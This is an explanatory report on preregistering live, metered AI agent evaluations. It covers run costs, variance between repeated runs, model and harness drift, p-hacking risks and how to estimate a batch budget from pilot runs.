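# Preregistering live evaluations of AI agents: pilot runs, locked plans and later amendments

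## What is a live, metered agent evaluation, and what does it mean to preregister one?

An agent evaluation tests an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The evaluation is live when it calls a working model service, and sometimes real websites, instead of re-analysing stored outputs. It is metered when the provider bills by use, usually per token (a word or a piece of one), so the evaluator learns the cost of an attempt only after it has ended. Preregistering such an evaluation means writing down its hypotheses, design and analysis, with a date, before collecting the data they apply to.

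Preregistration is a long-established practice in medicine and a newer one in psychology. It is more complicated for live agent evaluations because repeating the same attempt can produce a different result and a different bill, and the services under test can change during the study.

### One run, from prompt to bill

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The task consists of a prompt, such as a request to book a flight, and a criterion for success. A program called the harness, or scaffold, sends the prompt to the model with general instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, such as a request to open a web page. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.

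*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives a notation for the loop. At step *k* the model receives a context *C*ₖ and generates a response *G*ₖ, and the tools return a result *R*ₖ. If the harness never shortens the conversation, the next context is *C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ + *G*ₖ + *R*ₖ, where the plus sign means "followed by".

When the run stops, a grader scores it. The grader can be code, another language model or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is its full record, from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. If a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

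The charge for input grows faster than the number of steps, because the harness re-sends the history at every step and the provider charges for it each time. Suppose the first context holds 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over *K* steps, the input totals 5,000*K* + 2,000 × *K*(*K* − 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the steps from 20 to 40 raises it about 3.7 times, from 480,000 to 1.76 million.

Providers reduce this cost with a cache, which stores the work already done on the repeated text so that they can charge much less for reading it again. Output tokens cost the most apiece, fresh input less, and cached input least. Even so, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that, across 500 software-repair tasks, cached history was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest cost in every phase of the work. Tools can add their own charges. OpenAI's price page, *Flagship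 models*, lists a per-minute charge for the rented containers in which an agent runs code, with a minimum of five minutes a session.

The choice of harness can affect the cost of a run more than the task does. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) projected from list prices that the same job on the same hosted model would cost $0.08 a run with the pi harness and $1.86 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the input the service could supply from its cache. An evaluator who tests "an agent" is therefore always testing a model and a harness together. An agent configuration is one such pair with its settings.

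### Why repeats differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the service should always take the most probable token, but two runs can still differ because of tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. These occasionally change which of two close candidates is chosen. One different token changes the context for the tokens after it, which may change the next tool call, and from there the runs can follow quite different strategies.

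Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much repeated runs differ. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bug reports, for a total of 60,000 runs. Repeats often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Each combination's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten repeats. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, and one combination at that setting still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

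Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, which hide most of the variation between runs on a single task. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

Costs also vary between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of their 500 tasks. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases two runs on the same task differed thirtyfold in total tokens. Much of the extra spending seems to have gone to redundant work, since agents in the more expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited files they had already handled. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

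### What "live" adds

All of this variation would exist even if the outside world stayed the same. In a live evaluation, the outside world also changes, starting with the model.

An evaluator buys a model by name, and the provider controls what the name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the model stays the same but the provider changes its delivery (such as safety filters or default settings), from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Providers sometimes disclose product drift. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's statement that one kind of Gemini name always points to the latest stable model. It also cites the release history of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of versions.

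Version drift is harder to notice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers collected in June and August from a pinned version of a hosted model. One measure of the model's behaviour halved while others held steady, and the model began to refuse two questions it had previously answered. The harness can also drift. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, including a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning. The model names stayed the same, and an evaluator who called the models directly would have seen no effect because the changes were in the harness and related products.

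Not every difference between Monday and Tuesday is drift, though. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked hosted models to rank candidate answers and then sent exactly the same requests again. Repeats agreed at 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, so almost all of the disagreement appeared without waiting a day. An evaluator who had compared only across days could easily have blamed the disagreement on an update.

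Tasks on live websites can go out of date when shops drop products or travel dates pass. WebVoyager is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and *RMSWeb* (2026) reports leaving out 55 of them because they were outdated and could not be fixed by changing the date. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes refreshing 270 tasks from another web benchmark to update stale dates and clarify the wording.

Prices change too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% three weeks after launch. In a study that used Luna before and after the cut, the early runs would have cost about five times as much per token as the late ones.

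### The terms, with an example

Suppose an evaluator has $500 to find out which of two agent configurations, A and B, completes more tasks. The evaluator splits 124 tasks at random, 62 to each configuration, and runs each task once, so the budget allows about $4 a run. These 124 runs are the *batch*, the main set of runs that the evaluation's claims are based on.

The *preregistration* for this study is a dated document written before the batch runs. It might predict that B completes more tasks than A, and it would state how the tasks were split, which models and prompts the evaluator will use, how the grader works and which comparison of the two success rates will be used to answer the question.

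The *lock*, or freeze, fixes the plan, the code and the prompts so that any later change is detectable. Our evaluator might upload all the files to a public registry that date-stamps them. In a real study, Zhu and Zhang froze every design constant before the first paid call. For one campaign, those constants included a plan of 3,312 calls and a hard limit of 3,632, with retries counting toward the limit.

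A *confirmatory analysis* is one that the evaluator specified before seeing the relevant results. Here, it is the planned comparison of A's 62 scores with B's 62. An *exploratory analysis* is one that the evaluator chose or changed after seeing those results. For example, if the evaluator notices that B did strikingly well on tasks with spreadsheets and then tests that difference, the test is exploratory. It may well be worth reporting as exploratory.

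An *amendment* is a dated note that changes the plan after it is locked and gives the reason. For example, if the provider announces after the lock that it will retire B's model next week, the evaluator writes an amendment naming the replacement. A *deviation* is any difference between what the plan specified and what the evaluator did, whether or not an amendment recorded it. Replacing B's model is therefore a documented deviation. If an outage cuts off three runs and the evaluator repeats them, although the plan specified scoring interrupted runs as failures, that is also a deviation, even if nobody writes it down. Preregistration permits both amendments and deviations, and it is useful because readers can compare the plan with what happened.

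### Where the practice comes from

Medicine adopted preregistration first. Drug developers had an incentive to publish only the trials that favored their products, and a public register makes it harder to hide the others. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries.

Psychology took up preregistration later, in response to its replication crisis. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, against 36% of the repeats, and that the effects had shrunk to about half their original size. Flexible analysis was suspected more than fraud, since researchers could try several reasonable analyses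 and report the one that worked. Free services such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted then made it easy to file a dated plan, and journals began to encourage the practice.

Preregistration is still new in AI evaluation. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a step-by-step protocol for an evaluation, from setting goals through registering a plan to writing the final report. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary for behavioural experiments on AI agents because they are cheap to rerun, whereas critics had argued that cheap reruns make it pointless.

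### The usual order of work

For a live, metered evaluation the steps usually run like this:

1. The evaluator drafts the plan. It includes decision rules, which say in advance which result will lead to which conclusion or next step.
2. The evaluator makes one or more pilot runs, also known as de-risking runs, to find faults and estimate cost. This is also the time to try out any instrument check, a test with a preset pass mark that shows whether the setup can measure what it is meant to measure.
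3. The evaluator revises the draft in the light of the pilot and locks the plan, code and prompts.
4. The evaluator runs the batch, usually under a cost cap, a spending limit at which the software stops or refuses further runs.
5. The evaluator carries out the planned analysis as written, before trying anything else.
6. If something has to change, the evaluator writes an amendment.
7. The report gives the confirmatory results, the exploratory ones under their own label, and every deviation.

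Amendments are listed sixth only for convenience. An evaluator may need one at any point after the lock, and it matters a great deal whether they had already seen results when they wrote it.

When to run the pilot is less settled than the list suggests. Carro and colleagues schedule pilot tests after preregistration, which puts the original intentions on record earlier, and ask evaluators to document any changes they make as a result. A metered budget is a good reason to pilot first, because the evaluator in the example can't compare the measured cost of a run with the $4 budgeted for it until at least one run has finished.

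## Why fix the plan before the runs?

An evaluator disappointed by the results can nearly always find a plausible reason to change something and try again. With enough possible changes, one will probably produce the hoped-for answer, whether or not it is true. A plan fixed in advance rules out most of those changes and lets readers see the rest.

### What an evaluator can change

Methodologists call these open choices researcher degrees of freedom. Vaccaro catalogues 31 of them for experiments with AI agents, from the version of the model to undisclosed pilot studies. In the example of configurations A and B, suppose the evaluator hopes that B will win, and the first results show no clear difference. Many changes are still open:

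| Choice | A change the evaluator might make |
|---|---|
| Model | Move B to a newer version of its model |
| Prompt | Reword B's instructions with its failed tasks in mind |
| Tools | Give B a better file editor |
| Step limit | Raise the limit, because several of B's runs ended unfinished |
| Retries | Repeat B's runs that hit a server error, but not A's |
| Exclusions | Drop ambiguous tasks, starting with those B failed |
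| Scorer | Give credit for partly completed tasks |
| Stopping point | Add tasks until B is clearly ahead, then stop |

Any of these could be justified, since servers do fail and some tasks are ambiguous. But an evaluator who looks for such problems only after a disappointing result, and mostly among B's failures, will correct the errors that hurt B and leave the ones that helped it.

Retrying a single run can change an evaluation's conclusion. Suppose A completes 28 of its 62 tasks and B completes 38 of its 62. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a *p*-value of 0.07, which means that if A and B were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%. If the evaluator repeats one of B's 24 failed runs and it succeeds, B has 39 successes, the *p*-value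 drops to 0.047 and the difference counts as significant. Repeated runs of the same task often give different results, so an evaluator who retries a few failures has a fair chance of getting one more success.

It is hard to know in advance which choices matter. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring of SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a smaller test on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, where agents serve a simulated customer. Changing the harness, which took one command-line flag, changed the same model's score by up to four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one harness, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another and came last under a third.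 With only one run per task, some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs.

By contrast, in a much larger test reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each attempted 642 coding tasks in three harnesses, and the choice of harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in success. The choice of model accounted for 2.7%, and differences between tasks for 32%. The harness did affect cost, and one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

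The disagreement may just reflect differences between the benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Its estimates range from 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are very uncertain, and the lower one could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 0.58. An evaluator with a new set of tasks won't know how closely rankings on those tasks agree across harnesses, and so can't assume that a late change of harness is harmless.

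Settings also vary between published results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that time limits differ substantially between entries on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulations of materials, discloses that its older results were produced with changing prompts and graders, that some agents had more attempts than others, and that some entries give the best of many runs. Scores on one of its repeated tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If such scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average be about 0.17 above the agent's true mean, so extra attempts can raise an agent's reported score even if the agent is no more capable. The benchmark's later comparison uses a frozen setup, which avoids much of this problem.

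### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose A and B are in fact equally good. A test at the 5% level will still report a difference 5% of the time, which is a false positive, and will correctly find nothing the other 95%. If the evaluator carries out *k* independent tests, the chance that every one finds nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

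1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Half of the false positives would favour A. An evaluator interested only in wins for B has a 2.5% chance of a false win per test, which still rises to 22% over ten tests and 40% over twenty.

In practice, however, these choices are correlated, because most of them reuse the same runs. If the evaluator drops three ambiguous tasks, the other 121 scores stay the same, and the new test will usually agree with the old one. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* allows for this by replacing the simple product with the joint probability that all *k* test statistics stay below the cutoff. If ten analyses were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, with a 5% chance of a false positive. *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining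 to detect rate of p-hacking* uses correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 in its simulations of researchers who choose among several outcomes. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, ten two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics have about a 17% chance of at least one false positive, compared with about 40% for ten independent tests and 5% for a single test.

Ten complete batches of new runs, each with a different prompt, would be closer to independent because chance variation would differ between batches. But they would all share the original split of the tasks. If B happened to be assigned the easier 62 tasks, every new batch would favour B.

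Statisticians can correct for ten tests if they know there were ten. The simplest correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to 0.5%. But often even the evaluator doesn't know the number. Vaccaro draws on an argument by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who called this problem the garden of forking paths. A researcher may run only one analysis, without knowingly searching for a result, yet would have chosen a different analysis if the data had looked different. The choice still depends on luck, and there are no rejected analyses to count. If the evaluator names the analysis before the runs, the data can't influence the choice.

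Deliberate or half-deliberate searching of this kind is called *p*-hacking. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) compiles 12 *p*-hacking strategies from the literature and simulates the effect of each on the false-positive rate.

### One question, 2,430 ways to ask it

Vaccaro's demonstration with language models concerns anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. Someone who has just been asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 km will probably guess a higher length than someone asked about 500 km.

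The design crosses nine models from three families with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither), three distances between the anchor and a neutral value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each, which is near zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when the estimate moves towards the anchor. In people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the specifications, it ranged from below zero, where the models' estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

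A researcher could therefore report either human-like anchoring or none, depending on which models and prompts they picked. The selected result could even look robust, because the researcher could truthfully write that the effect appeared in three models from different families and not mention the models in which it didn't appear.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative. It shows how wide a range of answers was available, but not how often researchers exploit such a range. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between models or questions, which a good study would report, and some is probably noise. The two outlier rules apply to the same answers, so the 2,430 specifications come from 1,215 sets of conditions. The models also answered only estimation questions. An agent that uses tools over dozens of steps has more settings to vary, but we can't tell from that alone whether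 its success rate would vary as widely as the anchoring index did.

### Does low cost make a plan pointless?

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) ran a series of economics experiments on GPT-3 for about $50. Horton doubted that preregistration would work for such studies. A registry suits experiments with a substantial fixed cost, but when an experiment takes $1 and 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be". Presumably a researcher could run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Horton preferred a norm of "push button" reproducibility, where anyone can copy the code, insert their own access key and repeat the study with different wording.

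Vaccaro argues that the low cost of rerunning experiments with AI agents is a reason to preregister them. In studies of people, the expense of recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions a researcher can try. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to adjust. Experiments with AI agents are cheap and have many adjustable settings, so a researcher can try many versions without the published paper showing it. Vaccaro also points to reviews of existing literature, which researchers register in a database called PROSPERO even though re-analysis costs almost nothing, because choices about which studies to include can change the answer.

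Economic theory supports the link between cost and searching. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) models a researcher who, after an insignificant result, keeps trying only if each further attempt costs less than a certain threshold. This threshold rises with the reward for a significant result. It is lower than the threshold for starting research at all, so at costs between the two, researchers carry out studies but do not *p*-hack.

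There is also some evidence from cheap experiments on people. IZA's *We Need to Talk about Mechanical Turk* describes studies that recruited participants through Amazon's low-cost online marketplace. Their published test statistics cluster around the significance threshold, with fewer than expected just short of it, which suggests *p*-hacking. This evidence includes no comparison with expensive experiments, so it can't show that low cost caused the pattern.

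Horton seems right that a registry entry can't prove that nobody ran the experiment beforehand. That is a reason to ask for more than a registration date, but a weak reason to do without a plan. In a later version of the paper, Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning acknowledge that researchers can easily "prompt hack", and recommend testing many variations of the prompt and publishing all the code.

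### What changes when runs are expensive

Neither Horton nor Vaccaro measured how the balance changes when a batch costs hundreds of dollars, so this part of the case rests on argument. Expense presumably discourages searching, since the evaluator with $500 can't try ten prompts on the full set of tasks and may not be able to afford a second batch.

Searching for a better result doesn't always require a new batch, though. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models a researcher who can get one by drawing a new estimate, at a cost that rises with each draw, or by adjusting an existing estimate, at a cost that depends on the size of the adjustment. Expensive runs raise the cost of new draws but not of adjustments. Our evaluator can exclude tasks or regrade the 124 stored transcripts under a more lenient rule for little or no money, and selective retries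 cost only about $4 each.

The expense of runs also makes a disappointing result more likely, because it keeps the study small. With 62 runs per configuration and success rates near 50%, B needs a lead of about 18 percentage points to reach significance. If B were truly 10 points better, a study of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the evaluator would have an inconclusive result and a strong temptation to improve it by changing which runs count or how they are scored. Since there would be no budget for another batch, locking the rules on exclusions and scoring probably matters more than promising not to rerun the batch.

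*Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) supports part of this argument with a model of a researcher who wants to publish a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. Each experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the researcher can run several in private and reveal only a positive one. In the worked example, the researcher gives up after four negative results. A false claim then has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of producing at least one positive result, compared with 20% in a single experiment.

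Preregistration limits the researcher to one experiment, but this may not improve what gets published if the researcher can also fake a positive result, which is more burdensome than running an experiment. In the example, the researcher values publishing a false claim at 70% of the value of publishing a true one. Without preregistration, this researcher keeps experimenting and eventually gives up, but with it, the researcher fakes the result when the only permitted experiment fails. If the false claim's relative value were below about 69%, the researcher would accept the failure, and preregistration would improve what gets published.

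With these numbers, the limit on repeats makes no difference in the model once an experiment costs more than about 27% of the value of publishing a true claim, because the researcher would stop after one failure anyway. The model leaves out the milder methods in the table above, such as a convenient exclusion, and assumes that the researcher is not especially reluctant to write off money already spent. Still, it suggests that a rule against repeats is least useful where runs are most expensive, and that a plan without access to the raw records may push a determined cheat towards something worse.

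### Other objections

Critics also point out that an evaluator can explore in secret, find a setup that works and then preregister it. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried. Researchers can still lie, but a false statement on record is riskier for them than silence, especially if others can inspect the raw outputs.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue that ordinary preregistration can't prevent p-hacking with LLMs, because anyone can query a released model before registering. They propose that researchers register the full procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune a prompt on that model in advance.

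To test this, the team ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumed to be human-written. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was actually lower about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%). The team also preregistered its own test, in which six of seven hacks failed on the next model.

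In the diary example, a model that guessed at random would choose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such hacks would fail on the next model by chance. The diary figure therefore shows how easily a researcher can select a lucky configuration, but it gives little evidence that a prompt which truly biases one model will fail on the next. Committing to a procedure in advance guards against lucky selection whether or not such a prompt would also work on the next model. Waiting for a newer model without that commitment would not protect against it, since four of the six models released after the team's registration still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack.

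The median wait for a new model in the study was about ten days. That wait may suit a researcher who uses a model as a measuring tool, but an evaluator who wants to compare two existing configurations can't use an unreleased model instead. A partial alternative is to keep the 124 tasks unused until after the plan is locked, so that any secret tuning has to be done on other tasks.

Publishing all the code doesn't remove the need for a plan. Vaccaro distinguishes whether others can reproduce a result from whether they should believe it. Published code lets others reproduce the final setup but leaves out the ones the researcher abandoned. Thomas and colleagues note that a hacked result can look perfectly reproducible, because the researcher chose the configuration for the answer it gives. Reporting extra checks with other prompts helps only if the researcher didn't choose those checks by their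 results too. Live evaluations also cost money to repeat. A sceptic would have to spend another $500 to rerun the comparison of A and B, assuming the provider still offered the same models.

Some researchers worry that strict plans will lead to fewer accidental discoveries. Vaccaro accepts the concern but replies that preregistration permits exploration as long as the report labels it, and that a surprising result becomes more credible if a second, preregistered study confirms it. Researchers may also have to report a planned analysis that they later recognise as a poor choice. Evidence on creativity is mildly reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports (papers whose plans a journal had reviewed before the results existed) with 57 ordinary papers on similar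 topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative. However, such ratings can't measure how many discoveries people failed to make because they stuck to a plan.

A harder objection is that any single preregistered setup is arbitrary, since its prompt and step limit are one choice among thousands of reasonable combinations. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) defines a risk that applies here, the probability of reaching a false conclusion with a setup picked at random from the reasonable ones. Preregistration doesn't remove that risk, even for a researcher who picks honestly. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. That is easy when each call costs pennies, but on a fixed budget, crossing two prompts with two step limits would leave about 15 runs per combination for each configuration, too few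 to conclude much about any one combination. Our evaluator would probably do better to test one setup and limit the claim to it.

Vaccaro also answers the complaint that preregistration favours significance tests over other methods. A plan can just as well specify an estimate with its margin of error, or a measure of how accurately a model predicts new data.

### Do preregistered studies report different results?

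If a fixed plan limits how much researchers search their data for an effect, preregistered studies should report smaller effects and more null results. Several comparisons in psychology find this. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports a median effect of 0.16, measured as a correlation, for preregistered studies. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* puts this 55% below the median for other studies. Its own sample showed no such drop, but it included only seven preregistered studies.

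The largest gaps in the share of positive results involve registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. Another comparison found positive results in 48% of preregistered studies and 66% of other studies.

Their own study matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found that the preregistered ones had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence for smaller effects and more null results, which it did not find.

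Outside mainstream psychology, the evidence is thinner. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviews 515 studies that looked for links between brain measures and psychological traits. At least one significant link appeared in 21 of the 26 preregistered studies (81%) and in 475 of the other 489 (97%). Sample sizes were similar in the two groups, so they don't explain the gap, but the gap depends on only five preregistered studies with no significant link. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, mention that an early form of registered report in parapsychology also produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles. Parapsychology is an interesting test case because most scientists expect its true effects to be zero.

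None of this proves that preregistration caused the differences. Researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful or test less certain ideas. Registered reports also change what gets published, because the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. They would contain more null results even if no researcher had ever searched for a significant result. Some researchers depart from the plans they file, which could hide a real benefit in comparisons like the one by van den Akker and colleagues. To separate these explanations, someone would have to randomly assign planned studies to be preregistered or not, and compare the results.

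## How well can one pilot run predict the cost of a batch?

Before locking the plan, the evaluator has to decide how many runs the batch will contain. On a fixed budget, that number depends on the average cost of a run. One pilot run gives a first estimate of that average, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a single run gives no indication of how large the error might be.

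### What goes into the bill

*VIVID* (2026), a study of agents that edit video, lists five sets of current token prices. A million tokens cost $2 to $10 as fresh input, a tenth of that as cached input, and $12 to $50 as output. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for writing to the cache. These charges add up fastest in long runs, where the conversation keeps growing.

The largest of these charges differs from one agent to the next. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), where agents make videos by writing code, cache writes made up 76% of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, while fresh input made up 55% of the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), output was 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens on coding tasks but 51% of its cost. An evaluator therefore can't estimate one agent's cost by counting its tokens and applying a rule of thumb from another agent.

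The harness also changes the number of tokens. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) weights each token by its relative price, so an output token counts four times as much as a fresh input token and forty times as much as a cached one. By this measure, a DeepSeek model used 0.35 million tokens per task in the OpenCode harness and 1.69 million in Claude Code.

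Retries and failed attempts also cost money, and published totals don't always list them separately. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that testing GPT-6 Astra cost $150, including trial runs, retries and attempts that the team later replaced. A reader budgeting for a similar study can't tell what the batch would have cost without them.

A pilot should include grading, because a language model grader can cost almost nothing or more than the agent. Grading 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, cost less than $4 with a small open model as judge. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, one agent cost about $400 per paper, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading added $66 per paper with a small judge model and would have added about $830 with a larger one.

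### What whole evaluations cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides one of the largest public accounts of what it costs to run agents on shared benchmarks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, it spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is an average of $1.84 a run, but costs varied widely. On a set of 50 coding tasks, the total ranged from $4 to $1,600 depending on the configuration. Higher spending didn't reliably improve results. On one web benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 completed 40% of the tasks, while another that cost $171 completed 42%.

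Costs in more recent evaluations span a similar range. A 300-task evaluation in *WebArena-Pro* cost between $166 and about $800, depending on the agent. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Video2World, a benchmark in which agents watch a video of a person or robot handling objects and write a simulation of the scene. Testing nine agents on its 222 tasks cost about $9,700, and the average cost per task ranged from $0.23 to $14.03 across agents.

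The widest cost gap is in *RobotWorld* (2026), where agents control robots. At list prices, its 84 tasks cost an estimated $34 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $9,913 with GPT-6 Astra. The two models used similar numbers of tokens (907 million and 941 million), so nearly all of the difference came from the price per token.

For the comparison of A and B, this means that a pilot of A is poor evidence about the cost of B.

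### The estimate

The usual calculation is simple:

batch cost = number of runs × mean cost per run.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) simulates choosing an agent on a limited budget. It estimates the cost of a full benchmark as the number of tasks times the mean cost of the runs observed so far. With a single pilot, that mean is just the cost of the one run.

Suppose our evaluator makes one pilot run and it costs $2. Knowing that this may be too low, the evaluator doubles it, which is a safety factor of 2, and budgets $4 a run. After paying for the pilot, $498 remains, and

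(500 − 2) / 4 = 124.5,

so the batch can contain 124 runs, or 62 for each configuration. If runs really average $2, the batch will cost $248 and half the budget will be left over. If they average $4, it will cost $496. If they average $5, the money will run out after about 99 runs.

Whether a factor of 2 is enough depends on how much costs vary between runs. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve, is a convenient model because costs can't fall below zero and a few very long runs pull the mean well above the typical value. Its spread is measured by σ, the standard deviation of log cost. About two thirds of runs cost between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median if σ = 0.5, and between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median if σ = 1.

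If the median is *m*, the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2). The chance that a single run costs less than the mean is Φ(σ/2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The chance that the mean is more than *f* times the cost of the pilot is Φ(σ/2 − ln *f* / σ). For the two values of σ, this gives:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single run costs less than the true mean | 60% | 69% |
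| Chance that the true mean is more than double the pilot's cost | 13% | 42% |
| The same chance, using the average of five pilots on random tasks | under 1% | about 13% |
| Safety factor that covers the true mean nine times in ten, after one pilot | 2.15 | 5.94 |
| Runs this factor would allow after a $2 pilot on a $500 budget | 115 | 41 |

A single pilot is therefore more likely to underestimate the average cost of a run than to overestimate it, and this becomes more likely as costs vary more. At σ = 1, even doubling the pilot's cost gives a high enough estimate only slightly more than half the time. A multiplier large enough to be fairly safe would cut the batch to a third of its size and reduce its statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference).

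Even an evaluator who knew the true mean couldn't predict the total cost exactly. For 124 runs, its standard deviation would be about 5% at σ = 0.5 and 12% at σ = 1. Both are small compared with the uncertainty from having only one pilot.

### How much do costs really vary?

Costs vary less between repeats of the same task than was assumed in either column of the table. Smékal took five coding tasks, described each in 12 ways, and ran every description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 2,700 runs in total. With the task, description and effort fixed, σ was typically about 0.29. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four repeats costs about twice as much as the cheapest, which implies a similar σ.

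A batch contains many different tasks, though, and costs vary much more between tasks. In Smékal's study the median cost of a run ranged from $0.11 to $1.16 depending on the task, which puts σ between tasks at about 0.97. Five tasks are too few to estimate σ precisely, and the medians combine runs at different levels of effort.

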